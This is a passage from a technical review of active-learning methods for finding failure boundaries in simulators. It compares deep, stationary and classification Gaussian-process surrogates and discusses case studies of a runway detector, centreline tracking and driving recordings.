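where each input runs from −2 to 2. The system fails when the inputs add up to −4/3 or less. With two inputs, the failure boundary is a diagonal line across a square, and the score rises from −0.95 to 0.95 over a strip about a sixth as wide as the square.

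Booth and colleagues compared three active searches. Two of them chose tests at random from the Pareto front of entropy and standard deviation. One of these fitted a two-layer deep GP and the other a stationary GP, both by Markov chain Monte Carlo with a Matérn 5/2 kernel. This pair shows the effect of non-stationarity most clearly because only the surrogate differs. The third search fitted a stationary GP by maximum likelihood and chose tests by the entropy method from *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, which accepts local rather than global peaks in the entropy to avoid bunching.

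With two inputs, Booth and colleagues ran each search 50 times, starting with 5 tests and ending with 30. The deep GP's median sensitivity started level with that of the stationary GP that used the same rule for choosing tests, but it soon rose above the other two and stayed there. All three searches did better than the same surrogates fitted to 30 evenly spread tests. The researchers report the sensitivities only in graphs.

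The deep GP's lead appeared to be larger with five inputs and 20 to 150 tests. The stationary GP with the entropy rule sometimes did worse than one fitted to a fixed, evenly spread set of 150 tests. Booth and colleagues attribute this to clustered tests, so the problem comes at least partly from the acquisition rule. Active learning can therefore do worse than a fixed set of tests if a poor surrogate and a narrow acquisition rule reinforce each other.

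The deep GP's larger lead with five inputs may have another cause besides the steep drop. The plateau function depends only on the sum of its inputs. A hidden layer can learn that sum, while a stationary kernel with a separate length-scale for each input cannot. Some of the deep GP's advantage may come from learning the sum, which would help even if the score changed gently.

### The cross-in-tray function

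The plateau's boundary is flat. The cross-in-tray function has two inputs and a more complicated boundary, which surrounds abrupt peaks in the output. Booth and colleagues started each search with 50 tests and continued to a total of 300, with 20 repetitions. Every method again improved with active learning, and the deep GP had a clear advantage.

In the plotted example run, the entropy rule clustered its tests, while the deep GP with the Pareto rule explored more of the boundary. The paper credits the combination of surrogate and rule for the result. Comparing the two surrogates that use the Pareto rule still isolates the effect of the surrogate, although each gets different tests because its own predictions guide the search.

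They also fitted a variational deep GP, but only to fixed designs. It did poorly with 30 tests on the two-input plateau and 300 on the cross-in-tray function, and comparatively better with 150 on the five-input plateau. They used fixed settings and acknowledge that tuning might have helped, so these results are evidence against using the method untuned on a small budget, but weaker evidence against variational methods in general.

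### The airfoil simulator

The third problem was a simulation of air flowing past the RAE-2822 airfoil, a standard wing cross-section, at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of sound. Its seven inputs were the speed, the angle of attack, the Reynolds number (which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity) and four numbers describing the wing's shape. A design failed if its lift was less than three times its drag. One simulation took 20 to 30 minutes on a single processor, or about 150 seconds on eight.

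Booth and colleagues started the deep GP with 100 evenly spread tests and let it choose 400 more, repeating the search 10 times. They did not run an active search with a stationary GP. The available comparisons therefore answer different questions:

| Comparison | What differs | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep and stationary GPs, each with 500 evenly spread tests | Surrogate | Deep GP |
| Deep GP with 200 tests, half of them actively chosen, and deep GP with 500 evenly spread tests | Choice and number of tests | Active search |
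| The same active search and stationary GP with 500 evenly spread tests | Surrogate, and choice and number of tests | Active search |

The first comparison shows that the deep GP predicted this simulator better from a fixed design. The last comparison combines two improvements, so it doesn't show how well a stationary GP would have done if it had chosen its own tests. All the failures occurred at low angles of attack and high speeds, so a stationary GP might also have found that region and concentrated its tests there.

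Stopping at 200 tests instead of 500 saved nearly 12 hours of simulation. That figure excludes the time spent fitting the deep GP, which would matter more for a faster simulator.

### How far these results extend to rare failures

Booth and colleagues designed their synthetic examples to have failure boundaries close to abrupt changes, where they expected a deep GP to excel. They say that a stationary GP may suffice when the boundary is simple or the failure regions are very small, and that in both cases their exploratory acquisition rule may do worse than the entropy search. The plateau results are a partial exception, because the deep GP still did better even though the boundary is extremely simple.

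The plateau's formula implies that failures fill 22% of the input space in the two-input version and 31% in the five-input version, so random testing would usually find one within a few tries. These experiments measure how well a surrogate traces the edge of a large failure region. They provide little evidence about how well it would find a region that fills one part in ten thousand.

Booth and Renganathan studied rare failures in their two-stage searches but did not compare surrogates. They used stationary GPs on the Herbie, Ishigami and Hartmann functions, which they considered plausibly stationary, and deep GPs on a four-input plateau and the airfoil. Their good estimates show that a deep GP can work when $p$ is around 0.0004, but not that a stationary GP would have failed.

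### Deep GPs in general active learning

More comparisons exist for the easier task of predicting the score accurately everywhere. Sauer and colleagues ran stationary, deep and treed GPs with the same acquisition rule, which picks the test expected to reduce the average predicted variance most. The table compares the two-layer deep GP with the stationary one. A "probability score" here rewards predictions that are accurate and whose stated uncertainty matches their actual errors.

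| Problem | Inputs | Tests | Repetitions | Deep GP compared with stationary GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggly and flat stretches | 1 | 10 to 35 | 100 | Much smaller error up to about 25 tests, slightly larger by 35, but a better final probability score |
| Peak and trough in one corner, flat elsewhere | 2 | 10 to 80 | 100 | Similar error, better probability score after about 35 tests |
| Side force on a rocket booster | 3 | 50 to 300 | 30 | Smaller error |
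| Drag on a satellite | 7 | 110 to 500 | 10 | Reached the target error of 1%, which the stationary GP missed |

The deep GP's advantage was therefore sometimes temporary and sometimes limited to its error bars, though better error bars are still valuable in a search for failures. In the one-input problem, some deep models overfitted the noise by the end, and three-layer models did so more often.

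In the rocket booster experiment, the choice of tests mattered as much as the choice of surrogate. When Sauer and colleagues fitted the models to 300 random tests instead of actively chosen ones, the deep GPs became substantially less accurate. The stationary GP did about as well as before, because active learning with it had spread the tests almost evenly anyway. Active learning with the deep GPs had put more than half of the tests below Mach 2, where the side force changes most, and the deep GPs' accuracy depended on those tests.

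The treed GP was the most accurate on the booster, but the comparison favoured it because Sauer and colleagues had replaced the proprietary simulator with another treed GP's predictions. It did less well elsewhere, getting a poor probability score on the one-input problem, performing about the same as the stationary GP on the two-input problem, and missing the 1% target on the satellite.

### A comparison that found no gain

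The group that developed the deep GP software also ran the deep GP studies above, so results from other researchers are especially useful. In *Active Learning via Heteroskedastic Rational Kriging*, Wang and Joseph (2025) compared that software with a stationary GP and their own new model. With each surrogate, they tested where its predicted variance was largest.

The deep GP did best on the two-input function with a peak and a trough. Wang and Joseph also tried it on five other functions with four to eight inputs, including formulas for a piston and for water flow through a borehole, but stopped it after a few steps because it was slow and performing poorly. It had no advantage over the stationary GP on the rocket booster's lift, with 30 initial tests and 40 added ones. Wang and Joseph suggest the sampler may not have fitted the model well.

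This appears to conflict with the booster result from Sauer and colleagues, but they modelled side force instead of lift, ran 300 tests instead of 70, and used an acquisition rule that considers the whole input space. Seventy tests may be too few to learn where lift changes abruptly. If so, a tester with a small budget should not count on a deep GP to help, even on a clearly non-stationary simulator.

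Wang and Joseph's own model lets the size of the score's variation change from place to place:

$$g(x) = \mu + \tau(x)\,Z(x)$$

Here $Z$ is a stationary GP and $\tau(x)$ is larger where the score varies more. The model was more accurate than the stationary GP in almost every experiment and over a thousand times faster to fit than the deep GP. Multiplying by $\tau(x)$ can direct more tests to a steep area, but it leaves the correlation between two scores unchanged, so the model still correlates scores on opposite sides of a drop as strongly as scores equally far apart in a flat area. Wang and Joseph tested the model on general prediction and have not tried it on failure boundaries.

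### Surfaces that jump

Most evidence on true jumps also comes from prediction. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* generated pairs of smooth surfaces separated by a flat boundary at a random angle, with a jump 6.5 times as large as the noise. A stationary Matérn 5/2 GP blurred the jump, while the paper's quantile-predicting neural network captured it. *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data* (2024) reports that neural networks with probability distributions over their weights can beat GPs at active learning when a system changes suddenly. Neither result shows that a non-stationary GP is the best remedy for jumps.

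The local Gaussian process in *Mind the Jumps* can treat some neighbouring tests as outliers and cancel their influence, so that tests from the far side of a jump do not distort the prediction. In most of the paper's experiments, at most 15% of the neighbours could be treated as outliers. Right beside a straight failure boundary, almost half the neighbours can lie on the far side, so this limit may be too low where accuracy matters for finding failures.

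The method takes about half a second per prediction, even with hundreds of inputs. That is fast for a few thousand predictions, but labelling a pool of a million inputs would take almost six days on one machine.

Improving the search rule may help regardless of the surrogate. In *Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments*, Prim, Quinlan and colleagues (2025) look for flight settings that bring several outputs to their targets at once, such as zero pitching and zero rolling torque. Their method explores until the surrogates give some input at least a 20% chance of coming close to every target, then tests the most promising input. It significantly outperformed existing methods for finding a single boundary, and it works with both stationary and deep GPs.

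### What to check before choosing a surrogate

An engineer can look for non-stationarity in the tests already run by using the same standardised leave-one-out errors as conformal AK-MCS, but keeping their signs. If the surrogate's error bars are right, these errors have a standard deviation of about 1 in every part of the input space.

An average over all the tests can hide the problem. Suppose 40 tests lie in flat areas, where the standardized residuals have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, and 10 lie near a steep drop, where it is 2. The mean square over all 50 is $(40 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 4)/50 = 1$, the value expected from correct error bars, even though the error bars are twice as wide as they should be in the flat areas and half as wide near the drop. Maximum likelihood encourages this because, with a zero mean and no noise, it sets the variance so that the mean square is exactly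 1 when each test is predicted from the ones before it. The engineer should therefore compare residuals by area, for instance near the predicted boundary and far from it.

The next step is to fit both surrogates to the same tests and compare them on held-out tests that neither surrogate was used to choose. Wang and Joseph use an *interval score*, where lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true score. An interval of width 1 that contains the true score gets 1, while an interval of width 0.2 that misses by 0.1 gets 4.2. Unlike accuracy alone, the interval score penalises a surrogate for giving narrow intervals that miss the true score.

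Held-out tests drawn from the operating distribution will rarely include a failure if $p$ is small. Comparing the surrogates' pass/fail labels takes fewer tests if we run both surrogates on a large pool of inputs and test some that they label differently. Each such test shows which surrogate is wrong. If the two were equally reliable on these inputs, six randomly chosen disagreements would all favour the same surrogate only about 3% of the time. This method misses failures that both surrogates label as safe, so some tests are still needed on inputs where the surrogates agree.

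The gap between a deep GP and a stationary GP can change as tests are added, so the comparison is worth repeating during the search. On the plateau function, the deep GP was no better at first but did better after a few added tests. On the one-input function of Sauer and colleagues, the deep GP did better early on, and the stationary GP then caught up.

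## What changes when a test returns only pass or fail?

Suppose a car is following a truck that brakes suddenly, and the tester varies only the gap between them when the braking starts. The time to collision at any moment is how long the car would take to hit the truck if both kept their current speeds. Its smallest value during the run is 3.2, 2.4 and 1.6 seconds for starting gaps of 50, 40 and 30 metres. These scores lie on a line that reaches zero at 10 metres, so the tester knows roughly where to look for a collision.

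If the simulator reports only whether the vehicles collided, the same three runs all pass. A near miss looks the same as a comfortable stop, so there is no slope to follow. Assuming a gap of zero fails, the tester can keep testing the midpoint between the smallest passing gap and the largest failing one. Five more tests locate the boundary to within a metre.

The information lost by seeing only pass or fail grows with the number of inputs. A linear score with ten inputs has eleven unknown coefficients, so almost any eleven noiseless measurements of the score determine it, even if every test passes. In *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, Vořechovský (2022) tried a linear boundary with ten inputs and a failure probability of one in a million, using only pass/fail results. The search needed about 500 tests to find its first failure.

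### Gaussian-process classification

GP classification assumes that a smooth hidden function $\eta(x)$ determines the chance of passing. The function has a GP prior, and a *link* converts its value into a probability. The two usual links are

$$\text{probit: } P(\text{pass} \mid x) = \Phi(\eta(x)), \qquad \text{logit: } P(\text{pass} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(x)}}$$

A test shows only whether the system passed, so we never observe $\eta$ itself. Write $y_i = +1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a failure. With the probit link, the posterior for the hidden values $\boldsymbol\eta$ at the tested inputs is

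$$p(\boldsymbol\eta \mid \mathbf{y}) \propto \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol\eta \mid 0, K)\prod_i \Phi(y_i \eta_i)$$

Each pass makes negative hidden values unlikely and leaves large positive ones almost untouched. The result is lopsided rather than normal, so the exact formulas for GP regression no longer apply. Most methods approximate it with a normal distribution that has some mean $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance $A$. The prediction at a new input then has

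$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{m}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top\left(K^{-1} - K^{-1}AK^{-1}\right)\mathbf{k}(x)$$

$$P(\text{pass} \mid x, \mathbf{y}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2(x)}}\right)$$

*Laplace's method* centres the normal distribution on the posterior's peak and sets $A = (K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where the diagonal matrix $W$ measures how sharply the log-probability of each result curves at the peak. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) combined this method with the logit link. *Expectation propagation* replaces each factor $\Phi(y_i\eta_i)$ with a scaled normal curve. For each curve in turn, it temporarily restores the true factor, computes the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts the curve so that the full approximation matches them. It repeats this until the curves stop changing.

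In *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) found expectation propagation more accurate than Laplace's method. They explain that Laplace's method makes overly cautious predictions because the posterior's peak stays close to zero while most of the probability lies farther out. In their illustration, the hidden value has a prior standard deviation of 5 and a single test passes. Using their formulas, we calculate that the exact chance of a second test passing at the same input is 91%. Expectation propagation gives 88% and Laplace's method gives 77%. In a search for failures, this excess uncertainty would lead to unnecessary tests.

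### Fitting an ordinary GP to the labels

A simpler approach is to code the results as +1 and −1 and fit an ordinary GP, as in the earlier two-test example with a pass at 0.4 and a failure at 0.6. With a length-scale of 0.3, that GP assigned almost no probability to a failure at 0.2 because it treated the labels as exact function values.

A classifier uses only the signs. If we make the prior variance of $\eta$ very large, the link acts as a step, and three hidden values with correlations $\rho_{12}$, $\rho_{13}$ and $\rho_{23}$ are all positive with probability

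$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{\arcsin\rho_{12} + \arcsin\rho_{13} + \arcsin\rho_{23}}{4\pi}$$

Reversing the sign of a value reverses the sign of its correlations, so this formula covers every combination of passes and failures. It gives these failure chances at 0.2, with the same kernel for both surrogates:

| Surrogate | Tests at 0.4 and 0.6 | Tests at 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP fitted to ±1 | 0.001% | Practically zero |
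| GP classification | 11% | 12% |

Bracketing the boundary more tightly barely affects the classifier.

Another shortcut codes the results as 0 and 1 and fits an ordinary GP to their logits, as Moss and colleagues did for the runway detector. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the tester first has to move the labels inwards, for example to 0.01 and 0.99. Converting the predicted mean at 0.2 back into a probability gives a failure chance of about 1 in 8,000 with these labels, but about 1 in 700,000 with 0.001 and 0.999. Both shortcuts keep the fast, exact formulas of regression and can still put the boundary in a sensible place, but their probabilities are much harder to justify.

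For a system that always gives the same result at the same input, the classifier's 11% means that 11% of the hidden functions consistent with the tests are negative at 0.2, not that the system fails 11% of the time there.

### Sharp boundaries from a smooth function

The hidden function $\eta$ can be smooth even if the system switches abruptly from passing to failing. Near a boundary where $\eta$ has slope $b$, the probit link takes the chance of passing from 2% to 98% over a distance of about $4/b$. A typical slope is the prior standard deviation divided by the length-scale. With a prior variance of 100,000 and a length-scale of 0.2, the slope is about 1,600 and the switch happens over a distance of only 0.0025. An ordinary GP would have to shorten its length-scale to fit such a jump, which may partly explain why classifiers did better on the discontinuous simulators of Betti and colleagues.

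The length-scale still limits the shape of the boundary. Increasing the variance makes $\eta$ steeper without making it cross zero more often, so a narrow failure region between two wide safe ones still requires a short length-scale. If the boundary is intricate in one part of the input space and simple in another, a stationary kernel still has to use one compromise length-scale for both.

A classifier is also no better than an ordinary GP at detecting a failure region that no test has hit. Suppose ten tests have all passed. If the hidden values are independent, the probability of ten passes is 1 in 1,024. If they are perfectly correlated and the variance is large, it is almost one half. The likelihood is therefore highest at an infinite length-scale, as it is for an ordinary GP when every score is the same.

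### When some tests have no score

Some scores are defined for only some inputs. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car waiting to join a main road. The score is the smallest distance between it and an approaching car, minus a safe minimum. If the self-driving car decides to wait, the two cars are never in the same lane, so there is no distance to measure.

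Their hierarchical GP uses a classifier to predict the chance $q(x)$ that the score is undefined, and an ordinary GP to predict the score where it exists. The chance of failure is

$$\pi(x) = \left[1 - q(x)\right]\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

The search otherwise follows AK-MCS and tests the input most likely to be mislabelled. Sadeghi and colleagues compared this method with a *masked GP* (an ordinary GP with every undefined score replaced by +1) and a GP classifier that uses only pass/fail results.

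The toy score is $\cos(8x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, except between 0.215 and 0.6, where it is undefined. In the driving problem, the inputs are the other car's starting position and speed $v$. The self-driving car pulls out with acceleration $a$ until it matches that speed, while the gap shrinks by $v^2/(2a)$. At 20 metres per second with an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 50 metres. The system fails when the other car starts beyond the sensor's range but is fast enough to come too close. Each search started with 12 tests, could add up to 150, and ran five times.

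| Surrogate | Toy: estimated $p$ (true 0.0369) | Toy: F1 | Toy: stopped? | Driving: estimated $p$ (true 0.0382) | Driving: stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical GP | 0.036 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.038 | Yes, after 81 tests |
| Masked GP | 0.019 | 0.66 | Yes, after 20 tests | 0.037 | No |
| GP classifier | 0.037 | 0.99 | No | 0.035 | No |

The toy function has two failure regions of almost equal width, one from 0.196 to 0.215 and the other from 0.982 to 1. The masked GP's results almost exactly match those of a search that finds the second region and misses the first. The missed region is a shallow dip, which the masking turns into a narrow strip beside a jump to +1. The search stopped after 20 tests with about half the failures undiscovered.

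In the driving problem, the masked GP estimated $p$ well but misplaced some of the failures. Its F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the classifier. Together with its estimate of $p$, this implies that about 9% of failing inputs were false-safe, and that false alarms offset most of them in the estimate. Sadeghi and colleagues explain that the artificial jump made the fitted length-scale extremely short. The error bars then stayed wide between tested inputs, so the surrogate mislabelled inputs on both sides of the boundary and the search never met its stopping rule. These errors might not matter to a tester who needs only $p$, but they matter to an engineer who uses the map to decide when the car may pull out.

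The classifier learned both maps well, but its predictions remained too uncertain for sampling to stop. Its low prior variance may have contributed. Sadeghi and colleagues set it to 100, compared with 100,000 for the classifier inside the hierarchical model. A smaller variance makes the link more gradual, which leaves more inputs near the boundary with uncertain classifications.

These small tests of the idea use one or two inputs, failure probabilities near 4%, and a formula in place of real driving software. The method also counts an undefined score as safe. A car that never joins the road avoids a collision but may be failing in another way, which would need its own score.

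### Labelling by the nearest test

Vořechovský's 2022 method does not use a GP. It transforms the inputs into independent standard normal variables, then gives each untested input the label of the nearest tested input. This surrogate has no length-scale to fit, and a jump in the score cannot distort it.

The search draws candidates from two sources. Some lie on nested shells around the origin, each leaving a tenth as much probability outside as the previous one. Once a test has failed, the method also considers inputs whose two nearest tests have different labels, since the boundary probably runs between them. It picks the candidate $c$ with the largest value of

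$$\psi = \sqrt{f(c)\,f(s)}\;\; d(c,s)^{N}$$

where $s$ is the nearest existing test, $d$ is the distance between them and $N$ is the number of inputs. The first factor is an average density and the second is proportional to a volume, so $\psi$ approximates how much probability the new test would settle. A candidate next to an existing test scores close to zero, which prevents the bunching that $U$ allows.

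The clearest success was on a shallow two-bar truss that either holds its shape under a load or snaps through. The score is the final height of the top joint, about +1 metre if the truss holds and −1 metre if it snaps. The search found its first failure on the 30th test and, after roughly 100 tests, accurately estimated the failure probability $p$ at about 0.000026. A smooth interpolation of the same heights oscillated so much that its estimate of $p$ was about 0.8.

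The method does poorly with small, closed failure regions. On the Rastrigin function, it estimated $p$ as 0.034 when the true value is 0.073. If an undiscovered failure region lies among passing tests, the two tests nearest any point inside it have both passed, so the second source never proposes that point.

For smooth scores, *Reliability Analysis of Performance Functions via Adaptive Sequential Sampling* (Vořechovský, 2025) replaces the nearest-test labels with a GP. The search keeps candidates with $\sigma/|\mu| > 1$ (equivalently, $U < 1$) and ranks them by $\psi$. On a two-input function with seven equally important failure regions, it estimated $p$ more accurately than AK-MCS did after 82 tests. Vořechovský also claims the method is efficient with many inputs, but tests it only on this function.

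### When the same input sometimes fails

A simulator with random traffic can return a pass and then a failure at the same input. A deterministic system can also appear random if the inputs omit something that matters, such as the weather in the runway images. Each input then has a failure chance $r(x)$, and the failure probability becomes

$$p = \int r(x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

The failure boundary becomes the set of inputs where $r(x)$ equals a level the tester chooses, such as 10%. A map of this boundary doesn't determine $p$, because inputs below the level also fail sometimes. If 1% of inputs fail half the time and the rest fail once in a thousand runs, the rest contribute about a sixth of $p$.

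GP classification suits this problem because the link now describes real randomness. With the probit link, $r(x) = \Phi(-\eta(x))$, and the surrogate's probability that $r(x)$ exceeds a level $\theta$ is

$$P(r(x) \ge \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right), \qquad \gamma = \Phi^{-1}(1-\theta)$$

The chance that $r$ exceeds 10% is different from the predicted chance that the next run fails. With $\mu = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the next run has a 7% chance of failing, but there is only a 1.5% chance that $r$ exceeds 10%. With $\sigma = 1$, the next run has a 14% chance of failing, and there is a 41% chance that $r$ exceeds 10%. More tests can reduce $\sigma$, but they cannot remove the randomness in the system.

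When the outcome is random, a single pass or fail carries little information. Estimating a 10% chance of failure to within 2 percentage points (one standard error) takes 225 runs at a single input. A surrogate needs fewer because it also uses results from neighbouring inputs, but noise can still send the search to the wrong inputs. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in experiments on human perception, where people guess correctly half the time even if they see nothing. The goal was to find the stimuli that people identify 75% of the time. At that level, a single answer scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the 0.5 range between guessing and perfect accuracy.

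Letham and colleagues compared acquisition functions over 280 repetitions per problem. With two inputs, every acquisition function beat evenly spread tests. With six or eight inputs, those that scored a candidate test only on the prediction at that point often did worse than evenly spread tests. Predictions are least certain at the edges of the input space, and a noisy pass/fail result there hardly reduces the uncertainty, so these functions kept choosing tests there. On a six-input problem, one of them placed 99% of its tests near an edge, compared with 47% for even spreading.

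Rules for choosing tests generally did best when they considered a test's effect on the whole map. Because a test has only two possible results, Letham and colleagues could derive exact formulas for the updated map, and choosing a test usually took less than a second. They recommend always including evenly spread tests when comparing these rules.

### Designing a graded score

Finding a better score may help more than finding a better kernel. On the four-branch function, Vořechovský's pass/fail surrogate gave stable estimates after about 80 tests, while a smooth fit to the scores was almost exact after as few as 20. But a numeric score doesn't always help. In the truss example, the heights barely change on either side of the boundary, so they contain little more information than pass or fail, and the jump at the boundary ruined the smooth fit.

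A graded score can also lead the search away from failures. In an example that Vořechovský takes from earlier work, a system fails when $x_1 > 2$ and $x_2 > 5$. Its score is $5 - x_1$ if $x_1 \le 2$ and $5 - x_2$ otherwise. Starting from the origin, raising $x_1$ to 2 lowers the score from 5 to 3, but raising it slightly further returns the score to 5. A search that follows low scores will tend to stay below $x_1 = 2$, where nothing fails. Using the larger of $2 - x_1$ and $5 - x_2$ as the score describes the same failures and avoids this problem.

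A misleading slope in the score makes the search waste tests or miss a failure region, but a score with the wrong sign gives the wrong answer however many tests we run. If a tester counts any time to collision below one second as a failure, a car that brakes late but stops safely will fail. The opposite error can occur if the calculation includes only the vehicles that the car has detected, because a missed vehicle then leaves the score high until the crash. The simulator has the true position of every vehicle, so the score should use those positions. The tester can also record collisions and check whether they agree with the score. If they disagree only occasionally, the tester can still use the graded score to choose tests and the recorded collisions to determine which tests count as failures.

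## Does the method find failures in aircraft, driving and robot systems?

The runway detector of Moss and colleagues is the clearest case of the method working on a learned system. It has only two inputs, and the surrogate is an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to the logits of the pass/fail labels. Moss and colleagues fixed its Matérn 1/2 kernel in advance, with a length-scale of about 0.9 for both inputs, and never refitted it. Fixing the kernel avoids the trouble maximum likelihood has when every early test passes, but it requires a good initial guess.

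Each round of the search chooses three tests. Here $\pi(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure, $\sigma(x)$ is the predicted standard deviation, $f(x)$ is the operating density, $t$ is the round number and $a$ is a constant.

1. Exploration picks the input with the largest $\sigma(x)\,f(x)^{1/(at)}$.
2. Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest $\left[\pi(x)(1-\pi(x)) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)\right] f(x)^{1/(at)}$.
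3. Failure sampling draws an input at random from the area where $\pi(x) + 0.1\,\sigma(x) \ge 0.5$, favouring common inputs and confident predictions of failure.

The exponent concentrates early rounds on common inputs and spreads later rounds more evenly. With $a = 1$, an input that is 100 times as common as another gets 100 times as much weight in the first round but only 1.6 times as much in the tenth.

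In 999 tests over 333 rounds, the search found 571 failures in several separate regions. The same number of random tests would have found about 6. Moss and colleagues then used the surrogate to label a grid of 250,000 inputs, weighted each input by its operating density, and estimated the failure probability at 0.0058. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

Nobody knows the true value. A random estimate with a 10% error would take about 17,000 tests, and 999 random tests would give an error of about 41%. If the surrogate's estimate is accurate to 10%, the method needed about 17 times fewer tests than random sampling. But an estimate can stop changing even when the search has missed a failure region. About 3,000 random tests would have given a rough independent check, with 17 expected failures and an error of 24%.

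A probability of 0.0058 is about one failure in 170, which is not very rare. It is the chance of missing the runway in a single image, not during a whole landing. An aircraft takes many images at similar angles as it descends, so the misses would probably cluster in a few bad approaches. Moss and colleagues also studied a rarer failure, with a probability of about 0.0004, in a simulated navigation problem with one input and random noise. About 9% of the tests their method chose for that problem failed.

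### Why the runway search used three rules

Moss and colleagues tested each combination of rules on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. They ran each search five times, with 90 tests per run.

| Rules | Relative error in $p$ | Share of tests that failed | Density of the likeliest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4% | 0.00029 |
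| Boundary refinement | 94% | 41% | 0.00025 |
| Failure sampling | 22% | 71% | 0.00186 |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18% | 19% | 0.00205 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 10% | 32% | 0.00171 |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 25% | 44% | 0.00197 |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% | 0.00243 |

Boundary refinement alone found many failures, but its probability estimate was almost completely wrong. It probably traced the rarer square and never found the more common one. Exploration alone estimated $p$ about as well as all three rules together, since five repetitions are too few to distinguish 4.4% from 3.6%. But it found only about 4 failures, compared with 27 for all three rules, and its most likely failure was only an eighth as likely as theirs. A tester who wants only $p$ could do well with exploration alone, but a developer who needs examples of failures to fix has good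 reason to add the other two rules.

With 999 tests on the same problem, choosing the tests by the three rules gave an error of 0.7%. The same surrogate had errors of 17% to 27% when the tests were random or evenly spread.

### Steering along the runway

Researchers at NASA and their partners studied a system that steers an aircraft along the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple controller steers. The system fails when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, for example by more than 40 feet. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) report that each simulated run takes about three minutes. At that speed, estimating a one-in-a-thousand failure rate to within 10% by random testing would take about 208 days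 on one machine.

The surrogate is a *dynamic tree*, which divides the input space into parts, fits a simple model to each and revises the divisions as results arrive. It is therefore non-stationary, like the treed Gaussian process. The search favours inputs near the predicted failure boundary.

The search mapped several failures that engineers could act on. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m., and its success rate fell sharply in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues placed a black square 10 pixels wide on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square had little effect in most positions but caused large steering errors when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

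He and Schumann compared two networks under the same kind of dirt. The first steered better overall, but the second was less sensitive to the dirt's position. They used the maps to design a monitor that switches to the second network when dirt appears in a dangerous position and restricts operation to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. A map of the failure boundary is more useful for this purpose than a failure probability. Neither study compared the tree with a stationary Gaussian process, so we can't tell from them whether non-stationarity helped.

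### Ranking 45,000 recordings of real driving

A busy junction takes more than two numbers to describe. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), working at the self-driving company Waymo, used 44,911 recorded stretches of driving in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. One neural network turned a top-down picture of each scene into 512 numbers, and a second compressed those to 12. Every candidate is a real recording, so the tester never has to generate a scene from these numbers. Together, the recordings also serve as the operating distribution.

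A full test simulates the recording 32 times and finds the smallest time to collision in each run. The score is the 25th percentile of those times minus 0.43 seconds. Sinha and colleagues chose the 0.43-second threshold so that exactly 1% of recordings, about 449, would fail.

Their method, BAMS, starts with a batch of random tests that uses as many simulations as 20 full tests, then chooses two more batches, each equivalent to 15 full tests. Like stepwise uncertainty reduction, it picks the tests expected to leave the least uncertainty about which recordings fail. It can also choose a partial test, which runs 5 of a full test's 32 simulations. BAMS models the partial test's score as the full test's score plus a difference, which has its own Gaussian process, and compares how much uncertainty each kind of test would remove per simulation.

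In a second stage, Sinha and colleagues used the surrogate to draw about 2,250 recordings with probabilities proportional to $\pi(x)^{2.5}$, ran the full test on each and reweighted the results. Because the full test determines which recordings fail, the estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. The table gives the share of all failures that this stage found and the error in $p$, calculated from the published variances.

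| How the first 50 units were spent | Failures found | Relative error in $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS (full and cheap tests, actively chosen) | 51% | 9% |
| Full tests, actively chosen | 39% | 10% |
| Full and cheap tests, randomly chosen | 46% | 12% |
| Full tests, randomly chosen | 37% | 24% |
| Cross-entropy method (adaptive, no surrogate) | 10% | 21% |
| Random baseline in the study | 5% | 37% |
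| Ordinary random testing, by formula | 5% | 21% |

Sinha and colleagues report that BAMS has a variance about 15 times smaller than their random baseline. That baseline samples according to random scores, which presumably gives the recordings unequal weights and makes the baseline worse than ordinary random testing. BAMS's variance is still about five times smaller than the usual formula gives for ordinary random testing, which would need about 11,600 tests to reach the same accuracy.

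The surrogate itself accounted for most of the extra failures found. With full tests only, a surrogate fitted to randomly chosen recordings found 37% of the failures, and active learning raised this to 39%. Active learning improved the estimate of $p$ much more, reducing the error from 24% to 10%. The experiment also shows that a few dozen results can be enough to rank tens of thousands of scenes if a good embedding is already available and the score is continuous.

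### When a cheap simulator helps

The shorter test in BAMS is the full test with fewer repetitions, so the two scores were bound to be similar. Scores from two different simulators can differ much more.

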